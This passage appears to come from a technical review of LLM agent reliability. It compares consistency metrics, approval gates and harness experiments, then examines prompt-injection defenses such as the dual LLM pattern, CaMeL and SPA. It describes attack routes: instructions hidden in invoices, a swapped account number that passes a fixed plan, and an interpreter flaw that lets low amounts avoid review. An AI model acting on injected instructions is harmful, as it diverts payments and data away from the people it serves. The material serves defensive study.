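Even the agreement on decisions is uncertain. When the test software could not find a decision in the model's answer, it entered the last option on the list, which for DataOps was quarantine. The logs do not distinguish these entries from real decisions. In *DFAH-Bench*, a July follow-up that shares some of these records, quarantine was Sonnet's most common decision in 49 of the 50 DataOps cases (Khatchadourian, 2026). An agent that puts nearly every case in the same category will agree with itself most of the time, whatever the cases contain.

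*DFAH-Bench* measures agreement by modal share, the share of runs that give the most common result. This produces higher figures than unanimity, which requires every run to agree. Sonnet 4's DataOps runs score 94.7% for the decision and 67.3% for the order of tools by modal share, compared with 84% and 26% by unanimity.

For the follow-up, Khatchadourian also tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and recorded arguments and results as well as tool names. Each model ran all 100 cases three times.

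| Model | Decision | Order of tools | Order, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

With three runs per case, the modal share cannot fall below 33%, so 45% is near the bottom of the scale. In about two thirds of the cases where all three decisions matched, the full paths still differed. Ten runs had no valid record, so Khatchadourian excluded all three runs of each affected case, leaving 570 of the 600 runs. One combination of model and task then had only 44 cases, one fewer than the planned minimum, so the results are descriptive.

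Results were much more consistent on a narrower task, in which two local models compared financial records in a workflow that always required the same four tools. They ran each case eight times. In all 99 cases with complete records, they repeated the decision, calls, arguments and results exactly. Much of the variation in the other tasks may therefore come from the freedom they give the agent.

Averages can also hide a changed path. Across 100 cases, the older Qwen 2.5 model scored 99.625% for both decisions and tool order because differences in two cases cancelled out. In one case, all eight runs decided to fix the record automatically, but one of them never called the tool that applies the fix. In the other, the path stayed the same but the decision changed.

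In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The agents chose similar types of action in similar proportions each time, but the order of those actions varied much more. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because larger models know more ways to solve a task.

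### Whether changing arguments matter

A case from *DFAH-Bench* suggests that variation in arguments can matter, contrary to Yagubyan's conclusion that it is benign. Sonnet 5 was given a record that lacked identifiers for a security. In all three runs, it called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate. But in the first run, it searched the history of earlier fixes with a different term and found nothing, while the other two runs found an entry showing that 50 earlier cases had ended in escalation.

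This case shows that runs with identical tool names can rest on different evidence. It doesn't show any harm, because the changed argument did not change the decision. If the rest of the record had been less clear, missing the precedent might have led to a different decision.

The two findings are compatible, because argument changes can be harmless on average while a few of them matter. Yagubyan's method also makes consequential changes hard to detect:

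- Argument consistency gives every argument equal weight. A wrong account number lowers the score as much as a reworded sentence in an email.
- It compares calls by step number. In the invoice example, run 3 omits `check_duplicate`, so its later calls line up with the wrong calls in run 1. The two runs score 0.25, although the four calls they have in common have identical arguments.
- The test of correctness examines only certain arguments, often loosely. An email announcing a meeting at 3 pm passes if its text contains "3pm", so most differences in wording cannot affect the result.
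- A correlation of 0.12 in a sample of this size is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to 0.3, and the upper end is close to the 0.32 for tool order. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a later study of coding agents, accordingly describes the association only as not significant.

Khatchadourian's measure has the opposite weakness, because it counts any change in an argument as a different path. In the same case, Sonnet also worded its reason for escalating differently in each run, so the path score would have been one third even if all three searches had been identical.

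Comparing only the tools' results avoids some of this problem. Agreement on results was 54.3% for Terra and 56.9% for Sonnet 5, still well below their agreement on tool names. Some changes in arguments must therefore have changed what the tools returned. But a tool that repeats the agent's wording in its reply would also produce a different result, so these figures don't measure how often the agent received different evidence.

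Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, offer Yagubyan some support. They tested how well several scores predict success, using five models and four sets of multi-step tasks. Among the scores based on agreement between runs, two usually worked best. One compared only the sets of tools used and ignored their arguments. The other used a second model to judge whether two runs had reached the same outcome. However, no type of score was reliable for every model and task.

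To reconcile the findings, a study would need to separate tool-call arguments by their function. Account numbers, amounts and search terms determine what the agent affects or learns, while the wording of a message often does neither. The study should match calls by tool instead of step number, record every result, and judge each run by its final effects, such as account balances. It could then test whether each kind of variation predicts failure. Variation in account numbers probably predicts failure, even if variation in wording does not, but neither earlier study tested the two separately.

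### When the record is incomplete

All these scores describe the recorded calls, which may not be all the calls the agent made. To test whether agreement would reveal missing calls, Khatchadourian deleted some from the records of completed runs.

The test used eight small arithmetic tasks in which the agent compares a ledger with a bank statement. In four, the agent had to fetch the numbers with three tools. In the other four, the prompt already contained them. Two local models ran each task three times, for a total of 48 runs, and repeated their decisions and calls exactly. Khatchadourian then made two altered copies of each record, one without its first call and one without any calls, and applied four checks:

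| Record | Agreement between runs | Schema check | Check for required tools | Comparison with a second record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | Accepts all | Flags 0 of 48 | Flags 0 of 48 |
| First call deleted | 100% | Accepts all | Flags 24 of 48 | Flags 48 of 48 |
| All calls deleted | 100% | Accepts all | Flags 24 of 48 | Flags 48 of 48 |

Agreement stayed perfect because identical records remain identical after the same deletion. The schema check accepted the altered records because a shortened or empty list of calls is still well-formed. The check for required tools detected the deletion only in tasks that needed tools.

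The second record came from the dispatcher, the part of the program that runs the tools. It logged each call as the tool finished, before another part of the program built the trace. Khatchadourian altered only one of the two records, so comparing them was bound to catch every deletion. The test therefore shows a weakness of agreement scores, but it does not estimate how often real records lose calls.

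The dispatcher's record may also miss a payment that other software resends after a timeout. The company needs the bank's statement to detect that.

### Repeated wrong decisions

A measure of consistency can reward an agent for failing reliably. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes as

> C = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. This is deliberate, because they want to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

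One of the arithmetic tasks in the deletion test produced such a failure. Its rule required the agent to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more. The difference was 2,000 cents, but one model chose to investigate in all three runs and made the same calls each time.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured how common consistent errors are. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using tools to search for and retrieve text. When an agent used at most two different sequences of actions on a question, its accuracy was 82–87%. With four or more, accuracy was 41–65%. Much of this gap is due to question difficulty, since agents tend to answer easy questions both consistently and correctly.

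The agent was consistent but wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model. These cases accounted for 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors. On the hardest questions, 52 of the 61 consistent results were marked wrong, although about 30% of those 52 were correct answers in another form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

Consistent errors limit how much repeated runs can help. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better. Three of the four models reached 87–88% accuracy this way but answered only 54–62% of the questions, and the fourth hardly improved.

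Requiring more agreement may not remove the remaining errors. *IRIS* (2026), which presents an agent system for studying structural phase transitions, includes a test of 53 cases in which a model had to choose a fix or stop. Each model, including GPT-6 Astra, decided ten times per case, and a fix counted only if the model chose it at least k times out of ten. Raising k from 1 to 10 hardly reduced the share of cases with a harmful fix, because the models chose the wrong fixes consistently.

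### Repeated permission

Some agents need a second model's approval before they act. Khatchadourian tested two such gates on simulated banking decisions: a general language model that returned its verdict as structured output, and a specialized service that chose from a fixed list. Each could allow an action, block it, or refer it for review if evidence was missing.

In one scenario, the bank accepts no new referrals after 15 September 2025, and a customer who otherwise qualifies asks for a referral link. The gate should allow the request if the clock tool returns 13 September, block it if the tool returns 17 September, and flag it for review if the time is unavailable. Khatchadourian built 36 such scenarios with three variants each and submitted every variant to each gate three times.

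| | Language model | Fixed-list service |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated verdicts | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Variants with a wrong verdict all three times | 9 | 46 |
| Allowed although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
| Blocked although permitted | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |
| Allowed although forbidden | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |

The service was the more consistent gate, but it was wrong more often than the language model. It also made different kinds of error. It never allowed a forbidden action, but it blocked many permitted ones and often approved actions without the necessary evidence. Eleven of the 648 requests produced no usable verdict, but even if all the missing verdicts favoured the service, it would match the rules only 54.9% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the language model. Khatchadourian wrote the rules for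 the test, and no independent expert has reviewed the expected verdicts.

A gate's decision can also depend on the agent's own explanation. In a separate test based on one referral task, the fixed-list service approved all 40 requests that lacked the current date. When requests included the date, which showed that the offer had expired, the service still approved 18 of the 20 with the agent's written reasoning but only 1 of the 20 without it. Removing the reasoning also shortened the input, which may explain part of the difference. If a gate relies on the agent's reasoning, ten identical approvals may all rest on the same unsupported claim.

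Khatchadourian also tested both gates in a working agent, on 90 tasks in a simulated bank with three runs per task. The agent succeeded in 121 of 270 runs with only structural checks on its calls, 81 with the language-model gate, and 70 with the fixed-list gate. The outcomes of 24 runs are unknown, which prevented the planned significance tests. They can't change the ranking on these tasks, because the seven unknown runs with the fixed-list gate could raise its total to at most 77, still below 81. But the ranking may not hold for other tasks. Across this experiment and two smaller ones, 47 of 1,080 outcomes are unknown.

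The success rates also don't show how well the gates judged actions. About a quarter of the actions never reached the gates because the input was too long, and the system withheld them as if the gate had asked for a review. The agent could try again, but a third refusal ended the run. With the language-model gate, 71 runs ended this way, and in 67 of them every refusal came from the size limit. The higher success rate without a gate also doesn't show that the agent had permission for what it did, since the benchmark measures task completion, not whether each action was justified.

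### What a high agreement score supports

A high agreement score shows that the recorded parts of the tested runs usually matched. It doesn't show that the agent's actions were correct, that the record contains all of them, or that the agent had permission. For invoice 1043, each of these questions needs different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the agent pay the right amount to the right account? | The invoice and the supplier register |
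| Does the trace contain every payment? | The bank's own statement |
| Was the agent allowed to pay? | The company's policy and the approvals in force at that moment |

Disagreement between runs can be more informative than agreement. If a supplier has only one valid account and two runs pay different accounts, at least one run is wrong, and a tester can tell this without knowing which account is valid.

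## An experiment that adds the constraints in stages

In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (August 2026), Dhage added a state machine and then a plan gate to the same agents and measured how often their runs matched. With the gate, three of the four combinations of model and task reached a perfect score over 100 runs. Runs can match because the agent had little room to act differently or because the log left the differences out. Both possibilities matter here, but most of the improvement probably comes from a change in what the log recorded. Mandl and colleagues, however, cite the result as a case where schema validation removed the variance that other controls had left.

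### Three versions of the same agent

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees and what happens to its output. Dhage tested three versions on two synthetic tasks, one in finance and one in law. Each task is a linear pipeline of four states with a known correct answer. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B, both small and open.

- **Baseline.** The model plans in free text and calls tools without constraints.
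- **Harness.** A state machine takes the run through the four states in a fixed order and forces one particular tool in each. Code checks the output and allows a limited number of retries. The model still writes a free-text plan.
- **Harness with plan gate.** The plan must also pass a fixed schema before any tool runs.

Forced tool selection is a setting on the request to the model. The developer can let the model decide whether to call a tool, require it to call some tool, or name the tool it must call. According to *define tools*, Anthropic's service forces a call by writing the beginning of the model's message, so the model can't explain itself before the call. Where Anthropic accepts forced calls, the model also skips its thinking. The vLLM engine uses constrained decoding for a named tool. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, this guarantees a call that software can parse, "not a high-quality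 one".

With one forced tool per state, the order of tool names can't vary unless a call fails. The model chooses only the arguments.

### Why the harness seemed to make agents less consistent

The main score, the reproducibility rate, appears to be the modal share of the complete record, with exact matching.

| Task and model | Baseline | Harness | Harness with plan gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
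| Law, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Finance, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Law, Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Without the gate, the harness raised the score in one cell, lowered it in two and made little difference in the fourth. This is odd, because the harness fixes the order of the states and tools. Dhage therefore split the record into layers and found that tool order, state order and output were already highly consistent, but the free-text plan was not. For example, one run might name a step "load_document" and another "Load Document".

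Exact matching requires every layer to match, so the overall rate R can't exceed that of the least consistent layer:

> R ≤ min(R_tools, R_states, R_output, R_plan)

If 68 runs write "load_document" and 32 write "Load Document", the score is 0.68 even when all 100 make identical calls. The harness did not constrain the wording of plans, so the score mostly depended on how many runs in a batch used the most common wording.

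Dhage calls the rise and both drops statistically significant. A simple test that treats each rate as a proportion of 100 runs gives p-values of about 0.07 for the rise and 0.08 for Qwen's drop, so chance could plausibly explain both. Gemma's drop on the legal task (p ≈ 0.01) is harder to attribute to chance. The harness may have changed the model's preferred wording on that task, but that would not be evidence about its tool calls.

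Splitting the score was the most useful step in the study because the first result would otherwise have looked like evidence that state machines make agents less reliable.

### Why the gate scored almost perfectly

With the gate, the system logs each plan as standard pairs of state and tool names instead of the model's own text. "Load Document" and "load_document" then produce the same record, so the log format itself removes this kind of difference.

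The plan also has almost nothing left to vary. The pipeline has four states in a fixed order with one tool in each, and the plan contains no arguments. If the validator requires the pipeline's order, exactly one plan is valid:

```
(state 1, tool 1), (state 2, tool 2), (state 3, tool 3), (state 4, tool 4)
```

If the validator accepted the four pairs in any order, 24 plans would pass, but the state machine would still run the steps in its own order. Because only one plan is valid, a program that wrote random plans and retried until one passed would also score 1.00 on this layer. Similarly, the way R-LAM's replay was measured guaranteed its perfect score.

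The experiment changed both the format of the logged plan and the check before execution at once. To separate their effects, a tester could take the plans from the version without a gate and standardize the spelling of step names before comparing runs. In Mandl and colleagues' terms, this compares only the properties that later steps use. If Dhage's own diagnosis is right, most of the variation would disappear without any gate. That would mean the gate contributed little to the consistency of the agents' actions on these tasks.

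The success rates don't show much of an effect either in the one case that allows a direct comparison. On the finance task, Qwen succeeded in 97% of baseline runs and 98% of runs with the gate.

### Two missed calls and 100 matching runs

Dhage's abstract says the gate "eliminates the effect entirely", but also reports that only three of the four cells reached 1.000. In the fourth, finance with Qwen, two runs failed because the model did not call the tool within the retry limit. Similar failures were about as common without the gate.

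These two failures are surprising if the harness really forced each call. Dhage used OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host the models. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* warns that a provider may ignore settings it doesn't support unless the developer sets `require_parameters`. Dhage pinned the providers, but that doesn't ensure they support forced calls. An ignored setting could explain the missed calls, though nobody has confirmed this. A response that hit its length limit could also cause a missed call.

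A perfect score in 100 runs also leaves room for failures. Suppose each run departs from the usual record with probability q, independently of the others. The largest q that would still give at least a 5% chance of 100 matching runs satisfies

> (1 − q)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

At 95% confidence, departures could therefore occur in as many as about 3% of payments. For the cell with two failures in 100, the upper limit is about 6%. A tester would need 2,995 runs without a departure to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

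A small test can easily miss such failures. The finance cell with Qwen had a 100% success rate when Dhage ran it 50 times and 98% when the test grew to 100. An agent that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure.

The limit also assumes independent runs. If all 100 went to the same server within an hour, a fault that appears only under heavier load could have gone undetected. The limit applies only to departures from the usual record, so it does not bound mistakes that every run repeats.

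### What the gate cost

Dhage argues that researchers who report perfect reproducibility should also report the resources used to achieve it, because once the score reaches its maximum, they can no longer use it to tell a useful constraint from an unnecessary one. The table gives the change in tokens and in median running time after adding the gate.

| Task and model | Tokens, against baseline | Tokens, against harness | Time, against baseline | Time, against harness |
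|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, Qwen | −14.8% | +2.4% | −14.2% | −12.1% |
| Law, Qwen | −16.7% | +3.1% | −24.7% | −21.2% |
| Finance, Gemma | −15.9% | +4.7% | +47.0% | +23.6% |
| Law, Gemma | −16.5% | +3.8% | +41.4% | +14.7% |

The full system used fewer tokens than the unconstrained agent in every comparison, and adding planning to the harness raised token use by only a few percent. Running time fell for Qwen and rose for Gemma. Dhage suspects that Gemma's plans failed validation more often and needed more retries, but did not count the retries.

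The token figures cast some doubt on this explanation. Retries would slow the median run only if they affected a large share of runs, and each retry uses tokens. Yet Gemma's token use rose by only one or two percentage points more than Qwen's.

Dhage considers the difference in running time robust because it grew when the test expanded from 50 to 100 runs. Gemma's delay relative to the harness rose from 14.4% to 23.6% on the finance task and from 5.2% to 14.7% on the legal one. But slower servers during the later runs could also explain changes this large. More runs reduce random noise but don't correct for changing conditions. Dhage acknowledges that the shared infrastructure affects timing more than the reproducibility scores.

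### Other experiments with graded constraints

No replication of Dhage's experiment appears to have been published. Mandl and colleagues summarize its results but don't repeat it.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports the closest controlled comparison. It measures correct actions instead of agreement between runs, and its gate checks individual actions rather than a plan. The correct action in its tasks depends on what has already happened, unlike in Dhage's pipelines. An agent manages a procurement project over 44 turns while the user requests steps out of order, cancels one, and asks again about finished work. A run succeeds only if the agent carries out every permitted request exactly once and does nothing else.

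Zhang and colleagues gave the agent the same projects under four conditions. In the first, the agent had only the conversation. The second added an accurate checklist, and the third gave the agent a direct instruction, such as "already done", at each turn. In the fourth, a gate also refused any action that the project's state didn't allow. The table shows success rates for ten-step projects, with 128 projects per cell.

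| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning at each turn | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Accurate checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Direct instructions | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Instructions and gate | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the high scores with the gate are also partly a result of the design. An agent with no memory that attempted every requested step would score 1.00 if the gate had a correct plan of the project. The last row therefore mainly measures whether the gate has the right information. The rise from the first row to the third is better evidence about the models, because there the model could ignore what it was told.

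The agent's wording also affected these scores. If the agent refused to repeat a step but quoted the step's completion code, the main scoring method counted the quotation as a repeat. Under an alternative method that did not count such quotations, the gate's advantage over instructions was no longer statistically significant in any test with Qwen3-235B.

The gate also depended on a model to work out which step each request referred to. When another model rephrased all the requests, this matching was still about 98% accurate, but success with the gate fell from 1.00 to 0.78. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognize a cue in ordinary text, strict enforcement lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score from 0.63 with the conversation alone to 0.55. In simulated airline customer service, where the rules are explicit, the gate raised Qwen3-235B's success from 0.39 to 0.54 but made no difference to the smaller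 model, which rarely tried to break the rules.

Two other comparisons are harder to interpret because they changed several components together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compared a harness without output validation, one with schema validation and one with full validation. Differences between models shrank in the harness with schema validation, and some appeared again in the one with full validation. But the harnesses also differed in tool descriptions, error messages or recovery features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of validation. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) combined typed checks on calls with deterministic execution. Over 40 runs with the same prompts and seeds, the standard deviation of the agent's score fell from 4.1 to 0.8. Some variation therefore remained, although the paper says deterministic execution guarantees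 reproducible outcomes.

### A better test of the plan gate

Dhage says that testing whether the gate works in general would require tasks with more than one legitimate path. The invoice agent could provide them. It may look up the supplier before or after checking for an earlier payment, and it should stop if it finds one. If the supplier's account has closed, it should refer the invoice to a clerk. A gate could then accept several plans, and the test would show whether the agent keeps choosing the same one. As *MasterControl Seventeen Every Time* (2026) notes, deterministic tools don't determine which of two valid procedures a model picks.

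The experiment should change one thing at a time:

| Version | What changes | What a difference from the previous version would show |
|---|---|---|
| Free plan | The model plans in prose, and a program standardizes the step names before comparing runs | (starting point) |
| Plan in a schema | The validator records errors but blocks nothing | The effect of the format |
| Plan gate | The validator blocks invalid plans and requests new ones | The effect of blocking and retrying |
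| Bound execution | The runtime allows only the calls in the accepted plan | The effect of making the agent follow its plan |

Every version should keep the same kind of record of the calls that actually ran, including their arguments and results. Yagubyan found that arguments varied more than tool order, so leaving them out would exclude the part most likely to change. The tester also needs a way to recognize correct runs that differ from one another. Sigdel and Baral wrote a set of acceptable traces for each task, allowing branches and steps in either order. They checked whether each valid call fitted at least one of these traces, given what the agent had learned so far. A simulated bank could provide a second check by showing who received money.

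The tester should spread the runs over many tasks. Thirty runs on each of 100 invoices would show more about the gate than 3,000 runs on one, because a single invoice may not require any close decisions.

The experiment should include current frontier models, but Dhage's harness won't work unchanged on all of them. According to Anthropic's developer cookbook, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 reject requests that force a tool call, while Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts them. For the three models that reject them, Anthropic suggests either naming the tool in the instructions and leaving the choice to the model, or using a strict schema. A tester could also offer only one tool in each state. The model then couldn't call a different tool, but it could still call none. The test should count these missed calls separately, since they may be the main way a run on these models departs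 from its planned sequence.

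## What a fixed plan does against injected instructions

Dhage's synthetic tasks included no attempts to mislead the agents. An agent that pays real invoices reads text from people who may want to steal from the company, and the model receives this text in the same stream of tokens as the clerk's request. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in an invoice for the model to follow, which is called prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable protection against this attack, and proposes restricting what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text.

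One such restriction is a plan that the model writes before it reads the invoice. The plan protects the choice and order of the steps, but not the values that pass through them.

### Which steps run, and with which values

In the step-by-step loop, an instruction in invoice 1043 could lead the model to make a second payment, skip the supplier lookup or email the supplier register to a stranger. With a fixed plan, the planner sees only the clerk's request and the tool descriptions. It finalizes the list of calls before any tool reads the invoice, so the invoice can't add, remove or reorder a step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

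The property holds only if an ordinary program makes the calls. SOTERIA's looser mode let a model depart from the verified plan, so it doesn't have the property. The property is also lost if the runtime sends tool results back to the planner after a failed step, because the new plan would then depend on untrusted text.

Values are a different matter. Suppose the supplier is new and not yet in the company's register, so the plan takes the account number from the invoice:

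```
plan   read_invoice  invoice_id=1043
       pay           invoice_id=1043, account=$s1.account,
                     amount=$s1.amount, currency=$s1.currency

run    read_invoice  invoice_id=1043
                     → account=X-9034, amount=418.00, currency=EUR
       pay           invoice_id=1043, account=X-9034,
                     amount=418.00, currency=EUR
                     → payment_id=P-9
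```

A fraudster has replaced the supplier's account number on the invoice with X-9034. The plan passes the structural gate, the payment is schema-valid, both calls run in the planned order, and ten reruns would produce the same two calls. A filter that searches for hidden instructions would find nothing, because the false account number is not an instruction.

The original plan, which takes the account from the register, prevents this theft. But the invoice still determines the supplier number that the agent looks up and the amount, up to the schema's limit of 5,000 euros. A fraudster who is already a registered supplier could put his own number on the invoice.

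### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs that increasingly separate the plan from untrusted text. In the simplest, *plan-then-execute*, the model commits to a list of tool calls and then fills in some arguments from what it reads. For example, if a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the model plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can make the body of the email say anything.

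The *dual LLM* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. For the new supplier's invoice, the pattern works like this:

1. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the account number in the invoice.
2. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable, `$account`.
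3. The privileged model requests a payment to `$account` without seeing its content.
4. Ordinary software inserts the number and makes the call.

An instruction in the invoice can now mislead only a model that has no tools, but that model can still return the wrong account. In a third pattern, *code-then-execute*, the privileged model writes the whole procedure as a program before any of it runs.

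Restricting the quarantined model's answers limits the damage injected instructions can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects a month's invoices for the accounts department. The quarantined model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. Instructions in a malicious file can at most cause that file to be included, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a real invoice. The restriction doesn't help when the model has to return an account number, because a fraudulent number looks like any other.

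Limiting a plan to a few harmless-looking tools does not make it safe either. If an assistant commits to using only commands that find and move files, an injection could still make it copy sensitive files to a public drive.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives machine-checked proofs about leaks of private data from agents with a fixed plan. In Dongol's threat model, the attacker writes the untrusted content and controls when the model obeys it, while the planner and the runtime monitor are trusted. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys injected instructions. The agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can learn nothing from it that he couldn't learn from the reference agent. This definition allows disclosures that are part of the task, such as telling anyone who asks for a meeting when the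 user is free.

A monitor can revoke tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If it revokes every tool that an injection could call and never restores them, then by the main theorem every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the times when the model obeys an injection are fixed in advance.

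For the invoice agent, this would mean revoking `pay` as soon as the agent reads the invoice, so it could never pay. Dongol points out that a monitor that denies every call is also relatively secure, so developers have to test task completion separately. The theorem also covers only leaks, and a payment to a fraudster's account isn't a leak.

### CaMeL: recording where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds a check on values. It trusts the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not what the tools return. The privileged model writes a Python program, and a special interpreter runs it:

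1. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, stating where the value came from and who may read it.
2. When the program computes a new value, the interpreter also tracks which earlier values it depends on.
3. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records of the arguments against a policy for that tool.

A policy for `pay` could require the account to come from the supplier register, which would stop the payment to X-9034. A policy for `send_receipt` could require that the recipient be allowed to read the payment details.

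Control-flow integrity holds even without policies. The protection of values depends on policies that someone has to write correctly for each tool. It also depends on the interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a flaw there that Garby and colleagues had reported. The interpreter can miss a dependency on a branch that the program didn't take:

```python
needs_review = False
if invoice.amount > 1000:
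    needs_review = True
```

For an invoice of 900 euros, the program skips the last line. `needs_review` then keeps the trusted label of the constant `False`, although the invoice determined its value. A fraudster could avoid the review by keeping the amount low, and a policy that checks only labels wouldn't prevent this. Garby and colleagues also found that retrying failed programs, as CaMeL does, can leak information, because whether a policy blocked a run may depend on private data.

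*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's task completion as still high and the success rate of attacks on it as near zero on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with injected instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models, but on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents and without any policies on values. Each model faced 949 attacks.

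| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks on its own, so they are too weak to measure how much protection CaMeL adds. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune to attacks in general, because participants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model tested.

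CaMeL also lowered task completion on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In some runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued as planned.

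### SPA: checking the flows before the first call

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) moves the check on values to the plan itself. Its threat model is broader than CaMeL's. The attacker may control outside content and some of the tools, including their descriptions and behaviour. SPA trusts the user's request and the deployer's security settings.

The planner writes a plan in JSON with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored value, call a tool, ask a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, and loop. The language has no arithmetic or free code, so a checker can see where every value goes. Each value has a confidentiality label and an integrity label, which records how far SPA trusts it. If the labels form a simple scale, a value x that depends on a and b gets

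> confidentiality(x) = max(confidentiality(a), confidentiality(b))
> integrity(x) = min(integrity(a), integrity(b))

Each tool has a maximum confidentiality and a minimum integrity for its inputs. The checker follows the labels through the plan and rejects the plan if any call breaks a limit. It also treats a branch's condition as an input to every step inside the branch, which covers the kind of dependency that CaMeL's interpreter can miss.

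SPA never repairs a plan. If the plan is malformed, a flow is forbidden or a tool fails, the request ends with an error, so the planner can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. But if `send_receipt` fails after the payment, the run also ends, and the supplier gets no receipt.

Suppose `pay` requires high integrity and invoices have low integrity. SPA then rejects the plan that takes the account from the invoice. It also rejects the original plan, because the amount comes from the invoice and the account from the register inherits the low integrity of the supplier number the agent used to look it up. If the company lowers the requirement for `pay`, SPA accepts both plans. The clerk could type the amount and account into the request, but that would leave little for the agent to do.

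The results on AgentDojo show the same conflict. All runs used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan only | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| With flow checks | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| With tool descriptions hidden | 14.1% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| With both | 6.7% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

Only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded against the fixed plan alone. Adding flow checks stopped these four, but completion fell by 24 points, and about 53% of runs ended because the checker rejected the plan. The benchmark may understate the value of the flow checks because its attacks mostly try to make the agent pursue a different goal, which a fixed plan already prevents. A test with falsified account numbers could give a very different result. The comparison also has no step-by-step agent, so it doesn't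 show how many attacks the model would have resisted without SPA.

Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by labelling individual fields, setting separate requirements for each argument, or raising a value's integrity after an explicit check. For invoice 1043, the check could compare the amount with the company's own purchase order.

### Text that reaches the planner anyway

A fixed plan offers no protection if untrusted text reaches the planner before it writes the plan. For example, someone who supplies a malicious tool can write its description so that planners select it over the genuine tool. CaMeL's planner relies on tool descriptions even more than a step-by-step agent does, because it has to write code to handle results before the tools return them. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add the format of every tool's results to the descriptions.

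SPA can hide the installed tools' descriptions from the planner. A model first invents descriptions of the tools that the request seems to need, and the planner uses those instead. Software then matches the invented tools with the installed ones. The matching failed in about three quarters of runs, which explains most of the low completion rates in the last two rows of the table.

Injected instructions can also reach the planner through stored data. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user has an agent retrieve an invoice on Monday and on Tuesday asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planner reads the stored invoice on Tuesday, an instruction in it can change the new plan. SPA therefore gives the planner only a description of each stored item, which an earlier planner wrote without seeing the content. The plan can retrieve the item itself during the run, and the item keeps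 its labels from Monday.

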